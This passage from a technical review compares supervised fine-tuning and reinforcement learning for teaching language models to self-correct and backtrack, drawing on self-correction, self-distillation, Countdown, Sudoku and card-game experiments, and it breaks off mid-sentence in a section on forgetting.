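The mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the student's own had shown up in language models before DeepSeek-R1. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems twice. After the first answer, whether it was right or wrong, they told the model there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution. Before training in self-correction, the model did worse on its second attempt because it changed more right answers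 to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

The team then tried SFT on two kinds of correction data: the model's own successful corrections, and its wrong answers paired with right ones to the same problem. They also made a version of each with added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone. All figures are percentages of the test problems.

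| SFT data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

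The best result was a gain of 1.8 points between attempts. Where SFT kept accuracy from falling, it did so mostly by teaching the model to change its answers less. In the last row, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse".

They also found direct evidence of the mismatch. During training, they measured how often the model corrected a fixed set of first attempts from the initial model, and how often it corrected its own current first attempts. Its correction rate rose on the initial model's attempts, even for problems outside the training data, but fell substantially on its own. The mismatch could be larger for a student that copies a different model's traces.

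SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the current model's attempts. Training on the model's own text was not enough, because a model can also earn the reward by giving its best answer first and then not changing it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to the initial model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving from one to the next. On MATH, the initial model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between attempts, while SCoRe's rose about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points.

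The gain was modest and depended on a reward designed specifically for correction. The failure of SFT here is also weak evidence against distillation from a strong reasoner, because all the data came from the model itself.

Later work has weakened the case for a special correction stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to revise its work without a second prompt or a bonus for improvement. s1's gains from SFT alone also weaken the case, although its scores don't measure how often the model corrects its own errors.

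### Whose text, and what signal

SCoRe differs from SFT in two ways. The current model writes the text, and a reward replaces the text to copy. On-policy distillation makes it possible to separate these two differences.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on traces | Teacher | The next token in the teacher's text |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for each next token |
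| Outcome RL | Student | One score for the whole attempt |

On-policy distillation is similar to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. The student gets far more detailed guidance than a single score provides, and gets it on its own mistakes.

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, write the loss as

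$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the student's attempt and $c$ the extra information. KL is a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. Training adjusts only the student's side of the comparison.

Kim and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both methods train on the student's own attempts, so they differ mainly in the training signal. GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. Self-distillation with the full solution in the teacher's prompt shortened the student's reasoning, and scores fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on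 AMC 2023. Training on the model's own text had helped in DeepSeekMath's earlier experiment with a fixed weighting, but here it did not make up for a harmful signal.

The harm comes from a teacher that already has the solution. On 100 problems, the initial model averaged 13,054 tokens per response with only the problem in its prompt, and used words from a list of ten associated with uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", 182.5 times per response. With a full solution in the prompt, including its reasoning trace, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. Because it had little left to work out, it wrote little of the exploration that a student without the solution needs.

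In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a teacher by giving a frozen Qwen3-8B the correct solutions to AIME problems and having it score wrong attempts. It gave an average probability of 94.5% to stopping at the end of a wrong attempt, but only 22.0% to a word like "Wait" at places where the attempt continued with one. This is the weakness in DAgger's guarantee, because an expert that doesn't recover from the learner's mistakes can't teach recovery. Outcome RL doesn't need such an expert, as long as some of the student's own attempts recover.

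### Shorter reasoning and unseen problems

The same kind of text is also harmful under ordinary SFT. Kim and colleagues had the initial model write 800 correct responses with the solution in its prompt and 800 without, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
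| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model wrote every response in both sets, and all of them were correct. The responses it wrote with access to the solution averaged about 2,000 tokens, while the others averaged about 12,000. A student can evidently lose the ability to work out a problem by copying correct text from a writer who already had the solution.

To test whether the missing expressions of uncertainty cause the damage, the team ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Each received an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This supports the idea that losing these expressions causes damage, but penalizing common words such as "actually" may hurt a model in other ways. Li, Cao and colleagues did little harm by removing such keywords from training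 traces, but the traces still contained the changes of approach. A penalty on "wait" may discourage the model from changing its approach as well as from using the word.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower scores. On chemistry questions, self-distillation improved accuracy faster than GRPO while greatly shortening the responses. The dataset's 2,400 questions fall into only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Kim and colleagues suspected that a model can safely drop exploration when new questions closely resemble the training questions.

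They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, in the mode without long reasoning, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training scores fell behind GRPO's. On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, self-distillation lowered scores most when the training set was smallest, and even training on the full set left the model below its starting level. GRPO's results on these tests improved as the number of training problems grew. A developer who tested only on familiar problems could easily conclude that self-distillation had simply made the model more efficient.

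The two papers reach different conclusions about updating the teacher during training. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates made the damage worse, because a more confident student became a more confident teacher. Yin and colleagues updated the teacher after every round, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 points higher across four competition tests than it did with standard self-distillation and a frozen teacher. As their teacher changed, its average probability of stopping after a wrong attempt fell from 90.4% to 41.3%, and its probability for words like "Wait" rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

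Several differences could explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues presented the solution as the model's own earlier reasoning, then asked it to solve the problem in its own way. They also started with Qwen3 with long reasoning turned off, which had less exploration to lose than Kim's distilled model. Updating the teacher probably amplifies whatever habit its advice already encourages, which was confidence in Kim's experiments and revision in Yin's. Yin's model revised so much that the team added training on shorter, verified rewrites to keep its responses from growing too long.

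## Puzzle experiments that train on search traces and then apply reinforcement learning

Puzzles let researchers control what kind of backtracking a model copies before reinforcement learning. A search program writes the traces, the researchers choose how many dead ends each one contains, and a few lines of code check every answer. Three studies did this with Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Small models trained on the traces learned to backtrack, though often in the wrong places, and reinforcement learning then made their backtracking far more useful. The choice of traces mattered a great deal, and training on some traces first gave worse results than skipping that step.

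### Learning to search from search programs

All three studies build on *Stream of Search*, which trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch only on Countdown. Its 500,000 training traces came from twelve search strategies. Some strategies were depth-first, following one line of moves to its end before returning to the last fork, and others were breadth-first, comparing several moves at each level before going deeper. Only about 57% of the traces reached the target. A second model of the same design was trained on a clean solution to each of the 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.3%, and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%.

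The first model had an obvious advantage because a search contains many attempts, while a clean solution contains only one. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace, whereas the search programs never make any.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues then trained the model further on its own output. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts, added about 5 points after three rounds. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces added about 6. Both reduced the arithmetic errors, as one would expect if a model needs practice on its own text to handle its own mistakes.

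The improved models also solved puzzles that the search strategies used to generate their training traces had failed to solve. They solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles whose original trace had missed the target, though another of the twelve strategies might have solved the same puzzles. On a stricter test of 10,000 puzzles that none of the twelve could solve, the models solved about 4%.

How much reinforcement learning helps may depend on the traces the model is trained on first. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) added steps of the correct solution to the model's own searches as subgoals. Reinforcement learning further improved the model trained on these traces, but the paper did not find this effect after standard SFT.

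### A student that repeats the search's mistakes

Qin and colleagues tested whether a model trained on search traces still does better than one trained only on solutions when both get the same amount of computation. They trained a 17-million-parameter backtracking model on depth-first search traces for 500,000 Countdown puzzles, 57% of which the search had solved. They trained a solution-only model on just the final paths for the 285,000 solved puzzles. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the solution-only model wrote many short answers and passed if any was correct.

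The solution-only model did better than the backtracking model whenever the two used equal computation. Even with its longest traces, the backtracking model solved only 102 of 200 new puzzles (51%). To find out why, Qin and colleagues counted how many wrong endings each model reached before it found a solution. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on puzzles where the search program had also made many. The solution-only model solved most puzzles within ten attempts.

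Increasing the model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not raise the backtracking model's score either, though it raised the solution-only model's. The search that produced the traces solves only 57% of puzzles, so a model that copied it perfectly would do no better.

Better traces helped somewhat. A mixture of 32 search strategies raised the score, but not to the level of the solution-only model. Leaving out one intermediate step in each line of search worked better. The model trained on these shortened traces solved 124 of the 200 puzzles and roughly matched the solution-only model, apparently because it could work out one step ahead without writing it down. (The paper describes these 124 puzzles as including all those the original model solved, but its own table shows that 19 of the 102 are missing.)

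Qin and colleagues then applied GRPO to the original backtracking model, using the same puzzles as in its supervised training. The model now solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the search. This lead is probably real, since chance alone would move a score on 200 puzzles by about 3 points. The model had also moved away from the search's methods. For a given number of mistakes, the puzzles it solved overlapped less than before with those the search solved.

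Part of the gain may come from exploring branches that the search program discards too early. To save time, the program uses a rule of thumb to discard unpromising branches, and sometimes it discards the only route to the target. SFT trains the model to skip those branches too. Rewarding correct answers reinforces the occasional attempt that explores one and succeeds.

GRPO affected the solution-only model differently. Its single-attempt accuracy rose sharply, though the paper reports the result both as 42.5% and as 82 of 200 puzzles, which is 41%. The model could already solve these puzzles within 64 attempts before GRPO. Afterwards its answers varied less, so extra attempts helped little. The dispute over pass@k concerns this trade-off, and it is unclear whether the backtracking model avoided it, because Qin and colleagues compared single traces before and after GRPO. The better searches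 might already have been among those the backtracking model could sample before GRPO.

On Sudoku, the first comparison had the opposite result. The backtracking model beat the solution-only model at all four model sizes, on boards with only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution has three moves, so a model loses little progress by starting again. A hard Sudoku has more than 50 empty cells, and starting again after a wrong guess also discards all the correct entries.

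They tested the explanation by changing the depth of both games. In a longer version of Countdown, the player makes the fifth number from the first four, then uses the remaining numbers to reach the final target. This reduced the solution-only model's lead and in some cases reversed it. Starting Sudoku boards with ten more cells filled in reduced the lead of the 38-million-parameter backtracking model, but the result for the 17-million-parameter models was unclear. Depth therefore seems to matter, but the quality of the copied search may matter too, since the Sudoku search solved 98% of its boards. The study did not apply GRPO to Sudoku, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds when the copied search is already good.

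### The same rewards for Qwen and Llama

Qin's models were trained on only one game. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues instead started with two general pretrained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and gave both the same 250 steps of PPO on Countdown. Both scored low at first, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen began improving around step 30, when its responses also became much longer.

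To explain the difference, the team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the traces: backtracking, verification, subgoal setting, and backward chaining. Subgoal setting breaks a problem into intermediate goals, and backward chaining reasons from the target to the starting numbers. In the puzzle with the target 16, "First, make 2 from 22 and 11" sets a subgoal, and "16 is 18 minus 2, so look for an 18" is backward chaining.

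Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any training on Countdown, and it checked its work and backtracked more often as its scores rose. Llama showed few of them at any stage. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviors caused the improvement. The team therefore added the behaviors to Llama before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to use only certain behaviors in the traces it wrote for 1,200 Countdown games. Each priming set had 1,000 training examples. After brief SFT on traces with all four behaviors, Llama improved under PPO about as much as Qwen, or more.

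Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had placeholder tokens that matched the length of the traces with all four behaviors. Llama reached only 30% to 35% after a warm-up on either set, so extra length alone did not help. Qwen did worse after the empty traces and stopped producing the behaviors it had shown before, so a warm-up can evidently remove useful behaviors as well as add them.

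Another priming set contained all four behaviors, but every solution in it was wrong. Llama did as well after this set as after the correct one. The earlier experiments on damaged traces found that student models still learn from SFT alone when many of the answers are wrong. The result here is easier to understand, because the model could also correct what it had copied during reinforcement learning.

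The priming experiments can't show which behavior mattered most, because every set with any reasoning included backtracking. The later training gives a hint, since after priming with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when a set combined backtracking with only one of those last two, that behavior survived. Whether reinforcement learning preserves a behavior seems to depend on what else the model can do.

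In a last experiment, the team warmed Llama up on mathematics other than Countdown. They had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite mathematical web pages as questions with reasoning and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. One version of this data was rich in the four behaviors and another had few of them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen only when it had trained on the rich version. Llama can therefore learn the behaviors from other mathematics, but they did not come simply from the web pages, because the team explicitly instructed Qwen2.5-32B to include them in the rich version. Llama was therefore partly copying a larger model.

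### How many backtracks to copy

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of backtracks in the warm-up traces. A trace with two backtracks enters a wrong branch twice, returns each time to the last good decision and then finishes correctly. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, each on traces with a fixed number of backtracks, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on the same task. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format.

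The experiments used Countdown, 9-by-9 Sudoku and Arc 1D. In Arc 1D, the model infers a rule from examples of colored rows and applies it to a new row. The final scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Task | Backtracks per trace | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
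| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

One backtrack was best for all three models on Countdown. It was also best for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one and at most 35.2% with any other number. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen reached 47.9% with reinforcement learning alone, so clean solutions were a worse start for that model than no warm-up. Cai and colleagues found that this model already retries loosely when trained only with rewards, often starting the whole calculation over. Copying clean solutions probably suppressed these retries, much as the empty traces did in the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B.

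On Arc 1D, backtracking can't explain why the warm-up worked. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen reached 23.4% with reinforcement learning alone and 90.1% with a warm-up that contained no backtracking. The traces for this task apply hand-written transformation rules, so they probably taught the model useful rules as well as a way of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning alone failed on Sudoku. The reward stalled at 0.1, the amount given for correct format alone, so there were no successful attempts to reinforce. A warm-up without backtracks was enough to fix this, and warm-ups with five backtracks roughly doubled or tripled the resulting scores.

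Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks in the warm-up. The trend for Countdown is convincing, but the rule about difficulty is based on three tasks that also differ in trace length and in the methods shown in the traces. Qwen 3B's Sudoku scores are also erratic, falling to zero with one backtrack and again with ten. The length limit may have contributed, since many attempts may have been cut off before giving an answer. This model's responses averaged between 7,000 and 7,700 tokens after the three warm-ups with backtracks, and training with long traces allowed at most 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, depending on the task.

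Response lengths also suggest how reinforcement learning affected the copied backtracking. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 109 tokens after a warm-up on clean solutions and 796 after a warm-up on solutions with one backtrack. The paper's sample trace with one backtrack is only a few lines long, so the trained model probably backtracked many times. On Arc 1D, the averages were 270, 474, 665 and 889 tokens after warm-ups with zero to three backtracks, an increase of about 200 per backtrack. The model apparently still made as many wrong guesses as its warm-up examples contained, which would explain why extra backtracks only lowered its scores.

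### Wrong traces and unrelated traces

Cai and colleagues also studied warm-ups with traces from the same model family. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on each task by reinforcement learning alone, then collected its responses to new problems and used them as the warm-up for a fresh copy. Correct responses usually gave a better result than reinforcement learning alone, and on some tasks incorrect responses did too. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on Countdown, the scores after the two kinds of warm-up were close, at 37.5% and 40.5%.

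These traces came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the fresh copy picked up some of the effects of that training before its own began. They are therefore weak evidence for a warm-up from the original model's own responses. The method also fails on Sudoku, where help is most needed, because no model trained this way solved a board and there were no correct traces to collect.

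The team then took the best backtracking set for each task and shuffled the traces and answers among the problems, so each trace had the right form but belonged to another puzzle. After training on this data, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. On Countdown and Arc 1D, the reward rose slightly over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. In one response, the model reached 933, wrote that this matched the problem, and gave an answer that did not follow from its own steps.

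This result is compatible with the maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which models learned well from search logs for the wrong maze, because each maze in that experiment still came with its own correct path. Cai and colleagues swapped the answers along with the traces, so SFT trained the model to give an answer unrelated to the question. A model that rarely uses the numbers in the puzzle has almost no successful attempts for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Wrong solutions to the right puzzle still show the model how to work with the numbers it is given.

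Training on failed attempts does not always help. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned Countdown by SFT from traces with several random wrong expressions before the right one. It did worse than the same model trained without traces. The paper used this result only as a reference point, but it makes sense because a random guess gives no information about what to try next, whereas a depth-first search returns to a particular fork for a reason.

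### What the reward adds to a copied move

The best explanation for these results is that copying teaches the model a move and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use that move. As in the simplified model of the Countdown puzzle, reward can hardly strengthen backtracking that almost never happens. A warm-up on traces with backtracking makes it common enough for reward to act on, and reinforcement learning then makes it more or less likely depending on whether it helps in a given situation. This also explains why Llama could learn from the same rewards after priming but not before.

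However, a warm-up on traces with backtracks also teaches the model the mistakes that come before them. A model that has copied traces with three backtracks has learned to take three wrong turns before it succeeds. Reinforcement learning can remove these wrong turns only if some attempts skip them and do better. On Countdown, one backtrack per trace may be enough to teach the model to backtrack without making the mistakes too hard to remove.

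In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial language to show that reward can select good moves more precisely than copying successful attempts. The language's rules replace one symbol with a string of others, for example b with dff. A small model trained from scratch on such steps then had to shrink a long string to a single symbol. Its responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve many problems by applying one rule at a time. A program could check whether every step was legal, but the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

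The team compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, trains the model on its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. After about 12,500 updates, most of the GRPO model's steps combined several legal steps into one. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also took many shortcuts, but most were illegal.

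Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attempts at the same problem. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and that a certain kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of the attempts that contain the step gives a total proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

GRPO makes a step more common if it occurs in a larger share of successes than of failures. For example, if an illegal shortcut occurs in 2 of 4 successes (50%) and 9 of 12 failures (75%), GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the successes, including the two that contain the shortcut.

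The same reasoning applies to a needless "Wait" in a puzzle trace. Copying preserves whatever appears in successful traces, while GRPO's updates also depend on what appears in failed ones. This fits the result of Kou and colleagues, whose model learned the word through SFT and lost it during reinforcement learning. It also fits the decline of backward chaining and subgoal setting in Llama after priming with all four behaviors.

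The formula also shows that timing alone does not fully describe reinforcement learning. The model had practised the individual steps in the artificial language, but the combinations were new to it. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could solve problems of that kind within 16 attempts. By practising repeatedly on its own attempts, it had learned to combine known moves into longer ones.

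A developer may be able to get some of this benefit without a reward formula. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) alternated between letting Qwen3-4B explore 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles and fine-tuning it on the results, including failed paths. The model solved more puzzles than one fine-tuned on correct solutions alone. It did better when it kept a short account of the failed branch after backtracking, which made it less likely to repeat the mistake.

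### From small puzzles to large pretrained models

These studies can't show that a large model needs a warm-up with backtracking. Qin's models had never seen any text except puzzle traces, so they had learned only what the traces contained. A large pretrained model may already backtrack occasionally, as DeepSeek-V3-Base did. A warm-up may then change how often it backtracks, or in what style, without teaching it anything new.

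The best number of backtracks is even less likely to carry over from puzzles. A dead end in Countdown is much easier to recognize than a faulty step in a long proof. A program could count the backtracks in a set of proofs, but adding more backtracks would not teach the model to find the error. The difficulty of finding errors may be the main reason large models fail to recover from them, and puzzles leave out most of this difficulty.

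Cai and colleagues also made a first attempt with MATH problems, using a Qwen model of only half a billion parameters. The model scored 20.8% after a warm-up on the standard step-by-step solutions and further training, and 25.7% when the warm-up solutions each contained one backtrack. But a much stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had written the backtracking solutions by inserting a mistake and a recovery into each one. The gain of about 5 points could therefore come from that model's clearer or more familiar wording. Isolating the effect of the backtrack would require a comparison group trained on solutions that the same stronger model had rewritten without adding a mistake.

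There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can build on a pretrained model's existing moves. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits, networks of logical operations such as AND and OR. After GRPO, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. But the moves it learned were combined simplifications rather than returns from an error, so this test supports the general mechanism more than any claim about backtracking.

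## Whether imitated backtracking carries over to new tasks

A new task can be a harder problem of the same kind as those in the training traces, the same problem under altered rules, or a problem from another subject. Reinforcement learning has the better record on altered rules and other subjects, but part of its lead comes from how researchers set up the copying. In the best-known comparison, the copying model's training data contained no reasoning traces. Most studies also measure only accuracy, which can change for reasons unrelated to backtracking. The few that examine backtracking more directly suggest that a model carries copied habits into new tasks very readily, even where they are useless, and that reinforcement learning after copying can make it better at recovering from mistakes.

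### Changing the rules of a card game

Much of the debate goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, on two tasks. One is GeneralPoints, a card game much like Countdown. The model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card's value exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt always states which rule applies.

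Suppose the cards are a jack, a queen and two fours. Under the training rule, (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4 = 24 is a solution. Under the new rule, one solution is 11 + 12 + 4 ÷ 4 = 24. A model that ignores the change will give the old formula, which uses two tens no longer in the puzzle.

The other task is to follow directions through city streets. The model learns to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" but must use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

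Chu and colleagues gave every model a first round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. They scored the models under the altered rules by the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of individual navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | After first SFT | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
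| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The RL-trained model gained only about 3 points on the card task, so it differed from the SFT model there mainly in not getting worse. It gained much more when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on routes in New York, it improved from 16.7% to 77.8% on routes in other cities, while the model given more SFT fell to 11.1%.

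The first round of SFT was necessary because without it, the Llama model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not grade, and every attempt at reinforcement learning on the text version of the card game failed. But after too much SFT, the model overfit to the old rules, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new ones.

In one reinforcement learning experiment, a program commented on each answer and the model could try again. With the same total computation, the model gained 0.48 points under the altered card rules when limited to one round, and 5.99 points when allowed up to ten. Practice in revising may therefore help a model adapt. But the program found the errors in this experiment, whereas a model that backtracks in its own trace has to find them itself.

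### Ignoring the instructions

The experiment provides little evidence about imitated backtracking, because the SFT data for the card game contained solutions without the reasoning behind them. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) describe this data as answer-only in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, and they used part of it to reproduce the result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Under altered instructions, accuracy usually rose briefly during SFT and then fell to almost zero.

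The collapse could mean that the models had lost the ability to solve the puzzles, or only that they had stopped following the instructions. To find out, the team built a fake version of each test. In Sokoban, the prompt specified 1 for up and 2 for down, but the scoring program still accepted only the original words. The models did about as well on the fake tests as on the original tasks, except for Qwen on the card game, where it had kept some ability to follow new card values. So the models could still solve Sokoban, but they answered with the original words regardless of the prompt.

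This is a predictable effect of SFT on a fixed prompt. If "up" always means up in the training data, the model can predict every answer without using the line that defines the word. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the definitions, drawing four random words as names for the moves in each Sokoban example and using several sets of values for the cards. Success on unseen instructions rose markedly, and success on the fake tests fell, as expected if the models had begun to use the definitions in the prompt.

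The remedy shows that SFT doesn't have to fail when instructions change, but it doesn't make the two methods equal. Chu's RL-trained model handled a new rule after training on just one, while Lin's models had trained on data in which the rule varied many times. Developers can add the changes they expect to the training data, but they can't anticipate every change.

### Harder puzzles of the same kind

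Lin and colleagues also tested whether copied reasoning helps with harder puzzles. They trained models only on 6-by-6 Sokoban boards with one box, then tested them on 10-by-10 boards and boards with two boxes. In the card game, the harder tests used five cards, or card values from 14 to 19 that never occurred in training. Models trained on answers alone did much worse on the harder puzzles. Models trained on reasoning traces transferred considerably better, and with varied prompts as well as traces, they matched or beat the RL-trained models used for comparison.

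Sokoban is a good test of planning because the player can push a box but not pull it. A wrong push may be impossible to undo, so the model has to find the mistake and backtrack in its trace before it makes a move. Success rates alone don't show whether the model backtracked or had learned to choose better pushes from the start.

The traces came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same task. The team sampled 16 responses to each question from this model and kept the correct ones. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to both sides of this comparison too, and the result agrees with Wei and Kim's proof that copying can pass on a search method learned from reward.

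### From mathematics to other subjects

Varying the training data in advance is harder when the new task comes from a different subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned from long reasoning traces written by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. The second learned from short solutions that the same teacher wrote with its long reasoning turned off, and the third learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The team kept only teacher responses with correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

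| Tests | Before training | SFT on long traces | SFT on short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(Two averages for other reasoning are recalculated from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL and 45.2 for short solutions, which don't match its own figures.)

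The RL-trained model improved in all three groups. The student trained on long traces improved at other reasoning on average, but nearly all of that gain came from a planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. It gained 13 points on GPQA Diamond and lost 8 on a programming test, where the RL-trained model gained 11.

The largest losses from copying came on tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the student trained on long traces fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The student trained on short solutions fell about as far, to 41.4%, so copied backtracking can't be the main reason. Both students also dropped from 35.7% to about 3% on a test of recognizing false statements. Scores that low may mean that the students no longer answered in the expected form, rather than that they had lost the knowledge. Long traces look more harmful than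 short solutions on a commonsense test, where the student trained on long traces fell from 67.7% to 38.2% and the other fell only to 66.1%.

In a smaller experiment, Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, then checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token. The rank had shifted for only 14 tokens in the RL-trained model's response, but for 158 in the response of the student trained on long traces, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six instances of "Wait". The student had carried its copied backtracking into a task with little to reconsider once the title is in brackets. The team chose this single example for illustration, but it is what we would expect from SFT, because none of the training examples shows a question that doesn't need second thoughts.

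Training length can also change the result of such a comparison. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long traces, scores outside the training subject first fall, then recover and pass the starting model's. A team that stops training during the dip would conclude that copying doesn't transfer. The paper also reports that generalization depends on data quality and on the student model, and suggests that weaker students may copy the length of the reasoning without the patterns that help in other subjects.

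Lin and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained on bare answers with a fixed prompt. Performance rose briefly, then collapsed. More training therefore helps in one case and hurts in the other, and the obvious difference between them is what the model copies. For models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise tries to narrow the gap by filtering the training data. These results don't refute Huan's comparison, but they limit it to the particular training recipes it tested. Huan's survey of more than 20 released models also favored RL, though those models differ in many ways besides their training method.

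### Forgetting old skills

A drop on an unrelated test can also mean that training has damaged an old skill. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for SFT and GRPO, and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on older tests such as general knowledge and programming hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

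Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its original behavior on the new task. They measure this as

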